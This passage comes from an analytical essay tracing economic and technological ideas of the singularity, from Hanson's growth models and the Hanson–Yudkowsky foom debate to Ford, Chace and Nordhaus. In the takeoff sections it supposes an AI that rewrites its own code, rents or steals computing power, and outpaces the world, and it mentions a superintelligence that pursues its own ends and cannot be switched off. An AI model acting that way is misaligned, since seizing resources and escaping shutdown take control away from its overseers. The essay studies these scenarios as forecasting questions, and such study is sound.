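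The simple model has a sudden switch. In Hanson's second version, machines take over a range of jobs gradually, though the switch could still be quick. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the range as in a job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

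### Why 0.25 and 0.241 give such different results

Up to this point, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, in which general technology improves with the total amount that the economy has ever produced, and computers get cheaper with the total number in use over time. Growth is then

growth = α × growth of H/(1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

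where φ and ψ measure the strength of learning in general technology and in computers. Values of 0.23 and 0.89 reproduce the usual 16-year doubling time.

Now let machines take over a tiny part of labour's contribution, so that α falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and γ rises from 0.02 to 0.029. The doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. (The rounded values of φ and ψ in the paper give about 15 months, but the unrounded values give 13.)

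The cause is the fraction's denominator. With ψ at 0.89, the model multiplies γ by about nine, because cheaper computers lead people to use more of them, which makes them cheaper again. Adding 0.009 to γ therefore subtracts about 0.081 from a denominator of 0.087.

| α | γ | Bottom of the fraction | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.087 | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 13 months |
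| 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.003 | no steady growth |

In the last row, the formula no longer applies and growth keeps accelerating. When technology improves at a fixed rate, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14.

The example shows how close an economy with strong learning can be to runaway growth. It is hard to believe as a forecast, because even an ordinary shift from labour to computers would cause runaway growth in the economy that Hanson fitted. He used fixed rates of improvement for his main results so that they would be conservative.

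### Hanson against Vinge

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate on the Extropians list followed. Hanson thought discussions of the singularity made no progress because everyone had a different concept in mind, so he tried to keep the discussion to Vinge's.

In his own comment, Hanson disputed the claim that smarter machines would design still smarter ones faster and faster. He thought diminishing returns would make the task harder as the designers improved. Software had made chip engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's Law had not sped up. He also argued that a faster or cleverer mind lowers the cost of some kinds of work once, which makes output jump but does not by itself make it grow faster afterwards.

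On the list, Hanson tested Vinge's claim against world output (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He asked why, if faster processors meant faster progress, growth had accelerated for a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. He also asked why computers had become so much faster over the previous century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power. He added that output might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson replied that this had long been true and that the speed of adoption had limited growth all along.

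Finney's answer about total thinking power is good, and Hanson's own model supports it, because computers in that model have little effect on growth until they replace workers. Their disagreement about adoption was over the definition of the singularity, since ideas that accumulate in laboratories without being adopted do not change the rate of economic growth.

Hanson also objected to Vinge's claim that life after the singularity is unknowable, which he thought discouraged people from analysing it. He argued that a goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and they already have sciences of the mind. Vinge retreated to "qualitatively less understandable", a description that Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted was hard to object to.

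Hanson and Vinge still disagreed about speed, but they did not really address the same question. Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that it would make progress less understandable, which fitted both a fast and a slow transition. Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Hanson had wanted a claim about rates that economists could check, and Vinge's definition did not include one. Hanson pressed similar objections on Yudkowsky a decade later.

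### An economy of copied minds

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson proposes that the next jump could come from whole brain emulations, which are human brains scanned in enough detail to run as computer programs. They would not need superhuman intelligence. The first might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less. Investors would choose a few productive people to copy in huge numbers, and firms would train a few emulations thoroughly and copy the best. The number of minds would grow faster than the economy, so wages would fall to the cost of running a machine, far below what a human needs to live on.

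*The Age of Em* (2016) expands this sketch into a book about the work, cities and social life of emulated people, whom Hanson calls ems. Their economy doubles about every month.

Arnold Kling, on Econlib (2008), doubted that anyone could build such an emulation, because a brain depends on the experience of its own body. He wrote that an emulator that had never learned to catch a baseball with his body could not direct that body to catch one. A reader replied that a copied brain would include whatever the original had learned. This reply answers Kling's example but leaves open whether scans can capture enough detail. Hanson's growth model does not depend on whether brain emulation is possible, because any machine that can do a person's job at a low enough cost has the same effect.

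### Whether technology is still the cause

Hanson defined the singularity in economic terms but attributed it mostly to technology. "The key, of course, is technology", he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, so he did not claim that economic growth alone would produce a singularity. In the investment essay, technology changes the available projects while human preferences stay fixed. In the model of machine intelligence, cheap computers raise growth.

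In Hanson's account, the economy still partly explains the singularity, because it determines which technologies are important enough to cause one. Hanson reasoned that even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital very cheap, and manufacturing was less than 10 percent of US output. Farming, mining, energy and transport were each too small as well. Human labour was the only input large enough, so he looked for a machine that could replace it. If a new growth mode can begin only once the economy reaches a minimum size, past growth also helps determine when it begins.

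Hanson's singularity also does not require technology to accelerate. In the main version of his model, as in Nordhaus's simulation, economic growth speeds up while technology keeps improving at the same pace. Output would undergo its largest change since the Industrial Revolution, even though computer prices would follow their usual trend. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected technology itself to speed up.

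A defender of the technological definition could answer that the model still includes a technological change, since machines become able to do human jobs at a competitive price. Hanson assumes that this will happen and works out the consequences, but his model includes little detail about how engineers would achieve this, or how soon. The economy has a larger role in the version with learning by doing, because production itself improves the technology. This is also the only version in which runaway growth can occur.

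## One self-improving project or a whole economy: the dispute of 2007 to 2013

By 2007, people used "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's limit to prediction and Kurzweil's smooth curves. Yudkowsky (2007) divided the discussion into three schools in a September post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
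|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict a smarter mind, so the future after it appears is unknowable | Vinge |
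| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene | Good, Yudkowsky |

The schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than humans, requires a prediction that the Event Horizon school says no one can make. It also assumes that progress will continue at a human pace once the engineers are no longer human, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies.

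All three schools are about technology. The table leaves out a jump in economic growth, although Hanson had been circulating his work on growth modes since 1998. Vinge fits the table awkwardly, since he had called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and treated unpredictability as a result of it.

### Nine meanings and eighteen models

Sandberg, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, covered far more of the literature in his 2010 review. The last column here divides his nine meanings of "singularity" into technological and economic ones, which he did not do himself.

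| Meaning | Proponents Sandberg cited | Technological or economic |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | Both, with economic growth linked to technology |
| Self-improving technology | Gary Flake | Technological |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Technological |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name) | Technological |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Neither; it concerns what people can know |
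| Phase transition | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Neither in itself; it concerns new forms of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Sornette, West | Mostly economic; the gains from interconnection end in a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Modis, the Extropians' list of common questions | Either |
| Infinite progress | Few, if any | Either |

None of the nine is purely economic. Sandberg listed Hanson's model of machine intelligence under accelerating change, next to Kurzweil's law, although technology improves at a steady pace in the main version of Hanson's model.

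Sandberg also labelled 18 models and empirical estimates with the meanings they bear on. He gave fourteen the label "accelerating change" and none the label "intelligence explosion". Even Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations got other labels. They describe growth in computing power, but not what a smarter mind could do with it. Sandberg thought a real model of an intelligence explosion would require some understanding of superhuman minds, or at least a way to bound their abilities. He called this perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the field.

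The nearest thing he had was a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays constant. People are bad at telling apart levels of ability far below their own, so they would see little progress until the machine reached the narrow human range, which it would cross quickly. This would shock people even without any acceleration or feedback, so public surprise at a new machine is poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

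One of the economic models does contain strong feedback. Geoffrey West and his colleagues found that wealth and innovation rise more than in proportion to a city's population, and proposed

dX/dt = (Y₀/E) × X^β − (R/E) × X

where X is the size of the city, Y₀ sets how many resources it obtains, R is the upkeep of each unit and E is the cost of adding one. With β above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date if resources last. West's group expected resources to run short first and the city to collapse unless some innovation started a new cycle. Each cycle is shorter than the last, because the time available falls in proportion to 1/X^(β−1). If β is 1.2, a city that starts a cycle ten times as large has about 37 percent less time to find its next innovation. This singularity belongs to a whole economy, and it doesn't need a machine that thinks.

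Some writers close to Yudkowsky became wary of the word "singularity". In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cited Sandberg's review and explained that people associated the word with several claims the two would not defend.

### A firm that improves its own tools

Sandberg distinguishes a local takeoff, by one entity or small group, from a global one, by the whole economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about the same distinction on the blog Overcoming Bias, where they exchanged posts in June 2008 and, at much greater length, that November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in an ebook, which Häggström (2013) puts at 730 pages. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a very fast takeoff. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two also debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital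 in June 2011.

Hanson listed much common ground with Yudkowsky, including the view that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed mainly over whether a single hand-coded program would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that smarter machines could greatly speed up the growth of the whole economy, perhaps unevenly, but he could not accept that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would overtake everybody else in weeks.

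Hanson began with tools that people use to improve other tools. An economy is full of these cycles of mutual improvement, and most of them soon run out. He counted at most three bursts of such improvement in history that had substantially changed world growth. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that picks a promising set of tools, keeps its main improvements to itself and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

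Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and hypertext and demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart had planned from the start for his team to use its tools to make better tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. If so, a secretive project cuts itself off from most of the insights that would make it powerful. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

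### The designer that stays the same

Yudkowsky thought that an AI's output would feed back into its own abilities more directly than the output of Engelbart's team did. The team's tools improved each year, but the people using them had the same brains. He had set out the general idea in June 2008, when he distinguished a design process from its products. Natural selection makes cats and butterflies, and human thought makes dams and steam engines. Each good design makes others possible, so the products improve faster and faster while the process hardly changes.

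In Yudkowsky's account, the epochs of history are marked by rare changes to the process that does the designing, as when sexual reproduction changed natural selection and science slightly changed human thinking. An AI able to rewrite its own code would be the first designer that could redesign every part of itself, so he saw no reason why it should keep to Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of about a month. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, by contrast, might shorten the doubling time only to something like seven years. He objected that Hanson's method gave the same forecast for both. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, an average over innovations whose separate effects he did not know.

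One of Yudkowsky's main historical cases was the first self-copying molecule. All its copies together probably weighed less than a single mountain on the early Earth, but some copying errors made better copiers, and the search for good designs continued from those. He argued that replacing several tons of primitive life with a few modern cells would have moved the history of life forward by billions of years, even though life's total mass would have shrunk. This is an argument against measuring a singularity by output, because design can advance greatly while production falls, and production then catches up.

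Hanson replied that if changes to the design process matter most, capability should have grown fastest after the start of natural selection and of human culture, with smaller increases after writing and science. But he found that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth by broadly similar factors. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support.

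The test is weak for the first of those three transitions, because Hanson used the size of animal brains to measure growth before humans. He seems to have the stronger argument about farming and industry. But writing and science changed human thinking only slightly, while Yudkowsky's prediction was about a designer that could change itself completely. History has no example of such a designer, so it could not settle the dispute.

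### How far ahead one project could get

A takeoff can be very fast and still leave everyone with a share. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's theory addressed the speed of growth but not its inequality, and he listed conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead of the rest, including a design that depends on a few crucial choices, early wins that make later wins easier, and secrets that don't leak. He conceded that inequality had been extreme in one case, when the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every other. Farming and industry had produced much less inequality between competitors, which he attributed mainly to information becoming easier to copy.

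Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson was not sure he understood this, and did not see why AIs should gain more from early successes than human toolmakers do.

A simple sum, which neither of them made in these exchanges, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a project owns a millionth of the world's computing power and its software keeps doubling in efficiency. Everyone else can copy each improvement after a fixed delay. The project's lead is then

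lead = 2^(copying delay/doubling time)

and it needs a lead of about a million to match the rest of the world.

| Software doubles every | Others copy it after | Lead in efficiency | Project's capability relative to everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 year | 2 | 0.0002 percent |
| Week | 1 month | 20 | 0.002 percent |
| Month | 1 year | 4,096 | 0.4 percent |
| Week | 1 year | 4.5 quadrillion | 4.5 billion times as large |

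The last row is absurd as a forecast, because software would run into limits long before that. But the project would match the world after only 20 doublings, or 20 weeks. Hanson's view corresponds to the upper rows and Yudkowsky's to the last. Nobody had measured the doubling time or the delay. The project might also rent or steal computers, as Yudkowsky later suggested. If it had 1 percent of the world's computing, a lead of about 100-fold would be enough to match the world.

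Hanson later wrote in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that high-level design had made only a modest difference to the performance of AI systems over 60 years of research. This is some evidence that a leap from one brilliant redesign is less likely, but it does not rule out another of Yudkowsky's routes, in which somebody with money runs existing methods on an unprecedented amount of computing power. The economy matters more on that route than in the story of a machine in a basement, because it determines who can afford to start.

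The economics blog Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, but expressed surprise that he found it plausible at all.

### Trends against causes

The two also disagreed about what kind of evidence to trust. Hanson favoured the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases. Experiments support this for everyday plans. For example, people estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from a detailed plan.

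In his 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When the US central bank tried to use this pattern by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the pattern shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters should model the decisions that produce a pattern, because the pattern may not hold if those decisions change.

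Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's Law, which human engineers had produced with brains that run at a constant speed. Engineers who thought a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he argued that it would be strange if their next generation of chips still took 18 months. He had raised much the same point with Kurzweil, who had projected that Moore's Law would continue unchanged to the point where $1,000 bought a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going.

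Hanson thought that new theories were too easy to invent, and that people should first test them on familiar problems. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things", he wrote. Yudkowsky answered that people who take the outside view choose different sets of past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law and Hanson chose farming and industry, while someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly objects that Hanson never stated his rule for forecasting the next growth mode from the trend in past ones.

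Hanson was less sure of his trend than this suggests. He told Yudkowsky there was a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. The Lucas critique is a good reason to expect a trend to break when its causes change, but it can't be used to predict the size of the break. Yudkowsky admitted that his own approach gave only the direction of the change, which he thought was clearly upward.

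### Investing thought to get more thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to establish more than the direction of change. He distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, but took the main question about it from economics. An investor asks how much an investment returns and how soon the proceeds can be reinvested. Yudkowsky asked the same about intelligence. If a machine uses its intelligence to get better software or faster or additional processors, how much more intelligence does it gain? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

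He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 even without the late neutrons, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second.

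The delay before an investment pays off can therefore matter as much as the return. An investment that returns 0.1 percent in an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the investor can reinvest every hour, far more than one that multiplies money a hundredfold in a year. For the same reason, the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario rewrites its own code and rents computers before anybody builds a chip factory. Later models of software-only acceleration cover this fast route separately.

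He described three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", returns are only the logarithm of the effort. A machine that invests 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the gain only to 6.915, after which it practically stops growing. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy. AI then contributes a growing share of an economy that speeds up gradually, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short.

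Yudkowsky's evidence came from several fields.

| Case | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, with a fixed program | Exponentially more computing power | Steady gains in rating |
| Chess, with better programs | About a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power | A rating of 3,202, against about 2,700 |
| Computer chips | Exponentially more money and researchers at Intel | Computing power that grew faster than the spending |
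| Human evolution | Similar lengths of time for successive stages | No sign that each improvement took longer |
| Science | Papers that double about every 27 years | US productivity growth of 0.25 percent a year since the 1970s, down from 0.75 |

The first and last rows suggest sharply diminishing returns, while the others don't. Yudkowsky denied that the cases contradict each other, because each concerns a different kind of investment, and he wanted one model that could explain them all. He thought that extra minds would usually add less than faster or larger minds (ten chimpanzees cannot replace a human), and that better-designed minds would usually add the most.

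He gave particular weight to human evolution. The step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so brains apparently did not become much harder to improve. The comparison is suggestive, but it assumes that the two steps were about equally large, when they are marked off by species names that people chose, as he recognises in a note. Natural selection is also a blind search, so it is far from clear how its difficulties compare with an engineer's.

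Hanson objected to being portrayed as someone who thought only the number of minds mattered. Replying to a draft, he said that leaving faster and better minds out of a model did not mean he considered their effects negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission made Hanson's estimates predictably too low.

Yudkowsky attributed the most damaging objection to an imaginary critic, who says that "difficulty" and "knowledge" are made-up quantities that nobody measures. Intelligence has no agreed unit, unlike neutrons, which can be counted. Even where a good scale exists, as in chess, the choice of unit can change the conclusion. If every doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a program's rating, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, adds 600 points. For a program rated 2,700, that is a gain of 22 percent, which looks small. Yet the same 600 points multiply the program's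 odds of winning against a given opponent by about 32.

Yudkowsky replied that engineers who think a million times faster would clearly make quicker progress, even without a unit to measure it. This is a persuasive argument that progress would speed up, but his claim that each improvement triggers more than one other "of similar magnitude" needs a scale for comparing magnitudes. He also used practical milestones, such as a machine that could predict protein structures and go on to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely reached the first of these in 2020, but it was a specialised program that did not redesign itself, so milestones can also mislead. Yudkowsky sensibly proposed that both sides write down their return curves and say which historical facts would refute them.

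### The industrial revolution as the singularity

In the blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, which he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) declared that the singularity had already happened. He identified it as the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and said it was over by the end of 1918. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both assumed that it was still to come.

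Shalizi went through the usual signs of a singularity and argued that they had already appeared. Technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, life had changed in disorienting ways, and people had fused with machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information and controlled people. He did not think these systems were intelligent in the way people experience intelligence, but he described them as calculating without pause, expanding, and treating the people inside them as expendable.

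In Good's and Vinge's accounts a machine arrives and the economy adjusts to it, whereas Shalizi treats markets and bureaucracies themselves as the new, inhuman things and needs no thinking machine. His version explains how growth could accelerate so much while human brains stayed the same. It also explains why much of what people say about a future superintelligence, such as that it will pursue its own ends and that nobody will be able to switch it off, sounds like older complaints about capitalism and the state.

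The economist Mason wrote in *The Singularity Is Over* that Shalizi was exactly right. DeLong, whose estimates of world output Hanson had used, applied the idea to economic history but with different dates. In his view, the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns of modern life. DeLong's dates fit measures of growth better. World population grew more than twice as fast between 1950 and 1980 as in the first half of the century, so Shalizi's end date of 1918 is too early.

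A defender of Good would say that Shalizi leaves out the essential element, self-improving intelligence. A steam engine does not design a better steam engine, and the people who did design it were no cleverer than their grandparents. By the definitions of the three schools, the industrial revolution satisfies the core claim of Accelerating Change but lacks the feedback loop that defines an Intelligence Explosion. Shalizi could answer that companies and research laboratories redesign themselves and solve problems no single person could. That is true, but they rely on ordinary human minds and are limited by how fast people can confer.

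The New Atlantis objected that if people can debate whether a singularity has occurred, it cannot be the one its believers hope for. The objection is right about the believers, who want something unmistakable, but it is no argument against Shalizi's history, because he claimed that they had misjudged what a singularity would look like.

Hanson, who also counted the industrial revolution as a singularity, differed from Shalizi in expecting another.

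### Whose decisions drive the technology

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and an early developer of virtual reality, objected to the way such accounts describe technology as advancing by itself. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, he argued that people make technology and decide who profits from it. On this view, the singularity is partly a story that makes business decisions look inevitable. An automatic translation service, for instance, appears to do its own work but depends on huge numbers of translations that people have already made. Crediting the machine hides those people and makes it seem natural that the company running the computers gets paid and they don't.

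Yudkowsky recalled a debate with Lanier, who argued that calling computers intelligent would encourage people to act more mechanically. Yudkowsky asked whether a program would still not count as intelligent if its descendants built their own nanotechnology and flew to Alpha Centauri. This is a fair reply about whether machines could become powerful, but it doesn't address who makes the decisions in the meantime.

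Sandberg had already answered the general charge of technological determinism. He pointed out that models of population growth ignore each couple's reasons for having children, yet nobody calls them biologically determinist. In the same way, technology can follow a stable trend even though people make every decision behind it. This argument works as a defence of forecasting, but it doesn't answer Lanier's complaint about responsibility, since a trend can be predictable because a few companies keep making the same choice.

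Moore's Law may be an example. In a note to his 2013 report, Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations of the law. If so, the curve was smooth partly because of Intel's spending, and the difficulty of making better chips could have varied much more than the curve suggests. He thought the idea was testable, since someone at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he did not know how to test it with existing data.

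## Two meanings of economic singularity: the end of paid work and Nordhaus's tests, 2009 to 2021

Lanier worried that people would lose their pay to whoever owned the computers. Four years before Lanier's book, Martin Ford, the founder of a Silicon Valley software company, had argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that this loss of pay could prevent a technological singularity. Ford self-published the book on Amazon in 2009.

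Ford's argument depends on the order in which machines acquire abilities. A machine needs far less intelligence to do most routine jobs than to outthink every scientist, so companies will automate the routine jobs first. But the people who lose those jobs are also customers. Without wages they buy less, and as sales fall, nobody has much reason to pay for the research that would lead to superintelligence. A company can't prevent this by keeping its staff, because its workers buy only a tiny part of what it sells, while all the savings from automation go to the company.

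Vinge had expected competition to drive automation until it produced superhuman machines, but in Ford's account the same competition ruins the market that pays for automation.

### Who buys what the machines make

Every sale is also somebody's income. If machines replace workers, the money that used to go to wages goes to the machines' owners, and total demand falls only if nobody spends that money.

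In a hypothetical economy that can produce 100 units a year, workers receive 60 and spend it all. Owners receive 40 and consume half, and firms invest 20. Automation then cuts wages from 60% of income to 20%.

| Case | Workers and former workers spend | Owners consume | Firms invest | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Wages fall, nothing else changes | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
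| Owners consume three quarters of their income | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| The state moves 40 percent of income from owners to everyone else | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Firms double their investment | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

The second row is Ford's slump. Output halves because each cut in spending lowers somebody else's income, which lowers spending again. Owners still receive 40 in total, but half of the economy's capacity is idle and they have little reason to build more. In each of the last three rows, somebody else's spending replaces the lost spending.

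Ford's readers argued about the owners in a discussion that Ford joined on the forum LessWrong. One commenter expected a company with extremely useful robots to pay large dividends. Another replied that most people live on wages or state benefits, and that few could live for long on the interest from their savings. The reply is right about most people, but it concerns who gets the goods rather than total demand, which can hold up if a few owners spend enough. However, rich people tend to spend a smaller share of their income, so the rescue in the third row is the least likely of the three.

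Ford himself thought that governments would eventually have to use taxes to pay most of the population a supplementary income, because consumption would otherwise collapse. His argument is therefore a warning about what happens without redistribution, and a much weaker reason to think that a singularity cannot occur.

Investment is the most interesting case, because the machines themselves can be the product being bought. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology firms made capital expenditures of $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about double that. Spending on this scale supports demand while the building lasts. They add that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the spending, so somebody must eventually buy what the data centres produce. The buyers could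 be other companies or governments. An army that fears a rival's autonomous weapons will pay for better ones even if consumers are spending little. Ford's last step, from weak consumer demand to no investment in superintelligence, seems to overlook this.

Economic models have not really tested the argument, since most growth models assume that the economy always sells everything it can produce. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for example, assumes that output stays at its potential, and acknowledges that this excludes a recession caused by displaced workers, which is arguably what people who study displacement fear most. Ford's slump therefore remains possible, but it would require thrifty owners, a passive state and cautious firms all at once, and it would have to last long enough to stop military as well as commercial research.

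### Chace's economic singularity

Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, called the end of paid work the "economic singularity". In *Two Singularities*, written for the Singularity Weblog, Chace (2015) said that the next few decades might bring two singularities, and that readers probably knew only about the technological one. In *The Economic Singularity*, an article introducing his next book of the same title, Chace (2016) argued that machines would do anything people can do for money "cheaper, faster and better", and would keep improving.

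The payroll company ADP reviewed Chace's book for finance managers and quoted his definition of the economic singularity, the moment when AI makes most people "unemployed, and indeed unemployable" (ADP, 2018). He called this a singularity because the normal rules would stop applying and nobody could see what would follow. The result might be an authoritarian regime that controls the technology, or an economy so abundant that nobody needs a job. The blog post *disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024) credits Chace with coining the term.

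Chace, like Ford, expected the economic singularity to come before the technological one. A machine can take every paid job without surpassing people at everything because, as Chace (2025) wrote in Forbes, "There is more to life than jobs." He expected a gap of a few years between the two events and thought 2040 was a reasonable date for the economic singularity. He wrote that human inertia would hold automation back until then. He did not share Ford's view that unemployment would stop the technology, and a gap of a few years leaves little time for a slump to stop it.

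Economists had a standard answer, which they call the Luddite fallacy after the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people have money left to spend on other things, and other people find work making those. Chace accepted that automation had not yet caused lasting unemployment, but argued that the new machines would also learn the new jobs. In his review, *On Economic Singularity*, Hanson complained that the main evidence for this was a set of impressive demonstrations, and that people had given the same reason for expecting mass unemployment in every earlier automation boom. This was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2016, but it does not refute Chace's argument, which is about what follows if machines become able to learn any job.

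Chace's definition is also hard to test. He gave no threshold more precise than "most". Statistical offices count people without jobs but do not record whether they are unemployable or between jobs, and a generous state income could lead people to stop working while employers still wanted to hire them.

### How cheap computing could raise growth

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, wrote for other economists and warned them that his summary of the singularity would read like science fiction. He dated his first draft 1 September 2015, two days before *Two Singularities* appeared, revised it in January 2017, and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. His economic singularity concerns the growth rate, and people keep their jobs in the basic version.

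Nordhaus treated substitution in what people buy separately from substitution in how firms produce.

On the demand side, Nordhaus started from the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". A live string quartet still needs four players, as it did two centuries ago, while factories need ever fewer workers to make each radio. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to radios. If people keep going to concerts anyway, concerts take a growing share of spending, and their slow productivity growth increasingly limits the growth of the whole economy.

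Nordhaus considered the opposite case, which he called "Baumol's growth euphoria". Suppose people buy only information, which gets cheaper by 10 percent a year, and handicrafts, which don't. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts then grows at

(elasticity − 1) × 10 percent

a year. With an elasticity of 1.25 this is 2.5 percent. Computers made up about 2 percent of consumer spending in 2000, so the formula gives about 2.6 percent a decade later, and Nordhaus found almost exactly that. At the same rate, they would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

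Even when people spend all their money on information, total consumption grows only as fast as information improves, at 10 percent a year. Nordhaus still called this a kind of singularity in his 2015 draft. In the revision, he reserved the word for growth without limit, which can arise only on the supply side.

On the supply side, information is something firms use to produce, including to produce more of itself. Let Y be output, K the stock of information capital (computers and software), A the productivity of that capital, and α capital's share of income. Then

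growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Let A grow by 10 percent a year and labour stay constant. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly 1, α never changes. With α at one third, growth settles at 5 percent a year. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, α shrinks towards zero and growth stops. If it is above 1, firms keep shifting towards the input that is improving, and α rises towards 1. Labour then hardly matters, and the equation becomes

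growth of Y = 10 percent + s × Y/K

where s is the fraction of output that people save and invest. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, now rises by 10 percent a year, because each computer does more than the one before it. The last term therefore doubles about every seven years, and growth has no upper limit.

In Nordhaus's simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth passes 200 percent a year, the top of his chart, after roughly 70 to 80 years, but output remains finite at every date. The equation has the same form as Kurzweil's double exponential, with capital in place of knowledge, although Nordhaus does not mention this. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) describes Nordhaus's singularity as extreme exponential growth, which understates it because the growth rate itself keeps rising.

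According to *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Nordhaus's results depend mostly on two assumptions. Capital's productivity improves at a rate set outside the model, and capital and labour substitute easily for each other. The model therefore has an investment loop, in which higher output buys more computers, but no research loop, in which higher output would also speed up the improvement of computers.

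### Rising wages and a vanishing share

Nordhaus was surprised that wages also exploded in the simulation, growing by 200 percent a year by year 80. He wrote that capital ends up with nearly all income, but labour's small share comes from an enormous total.

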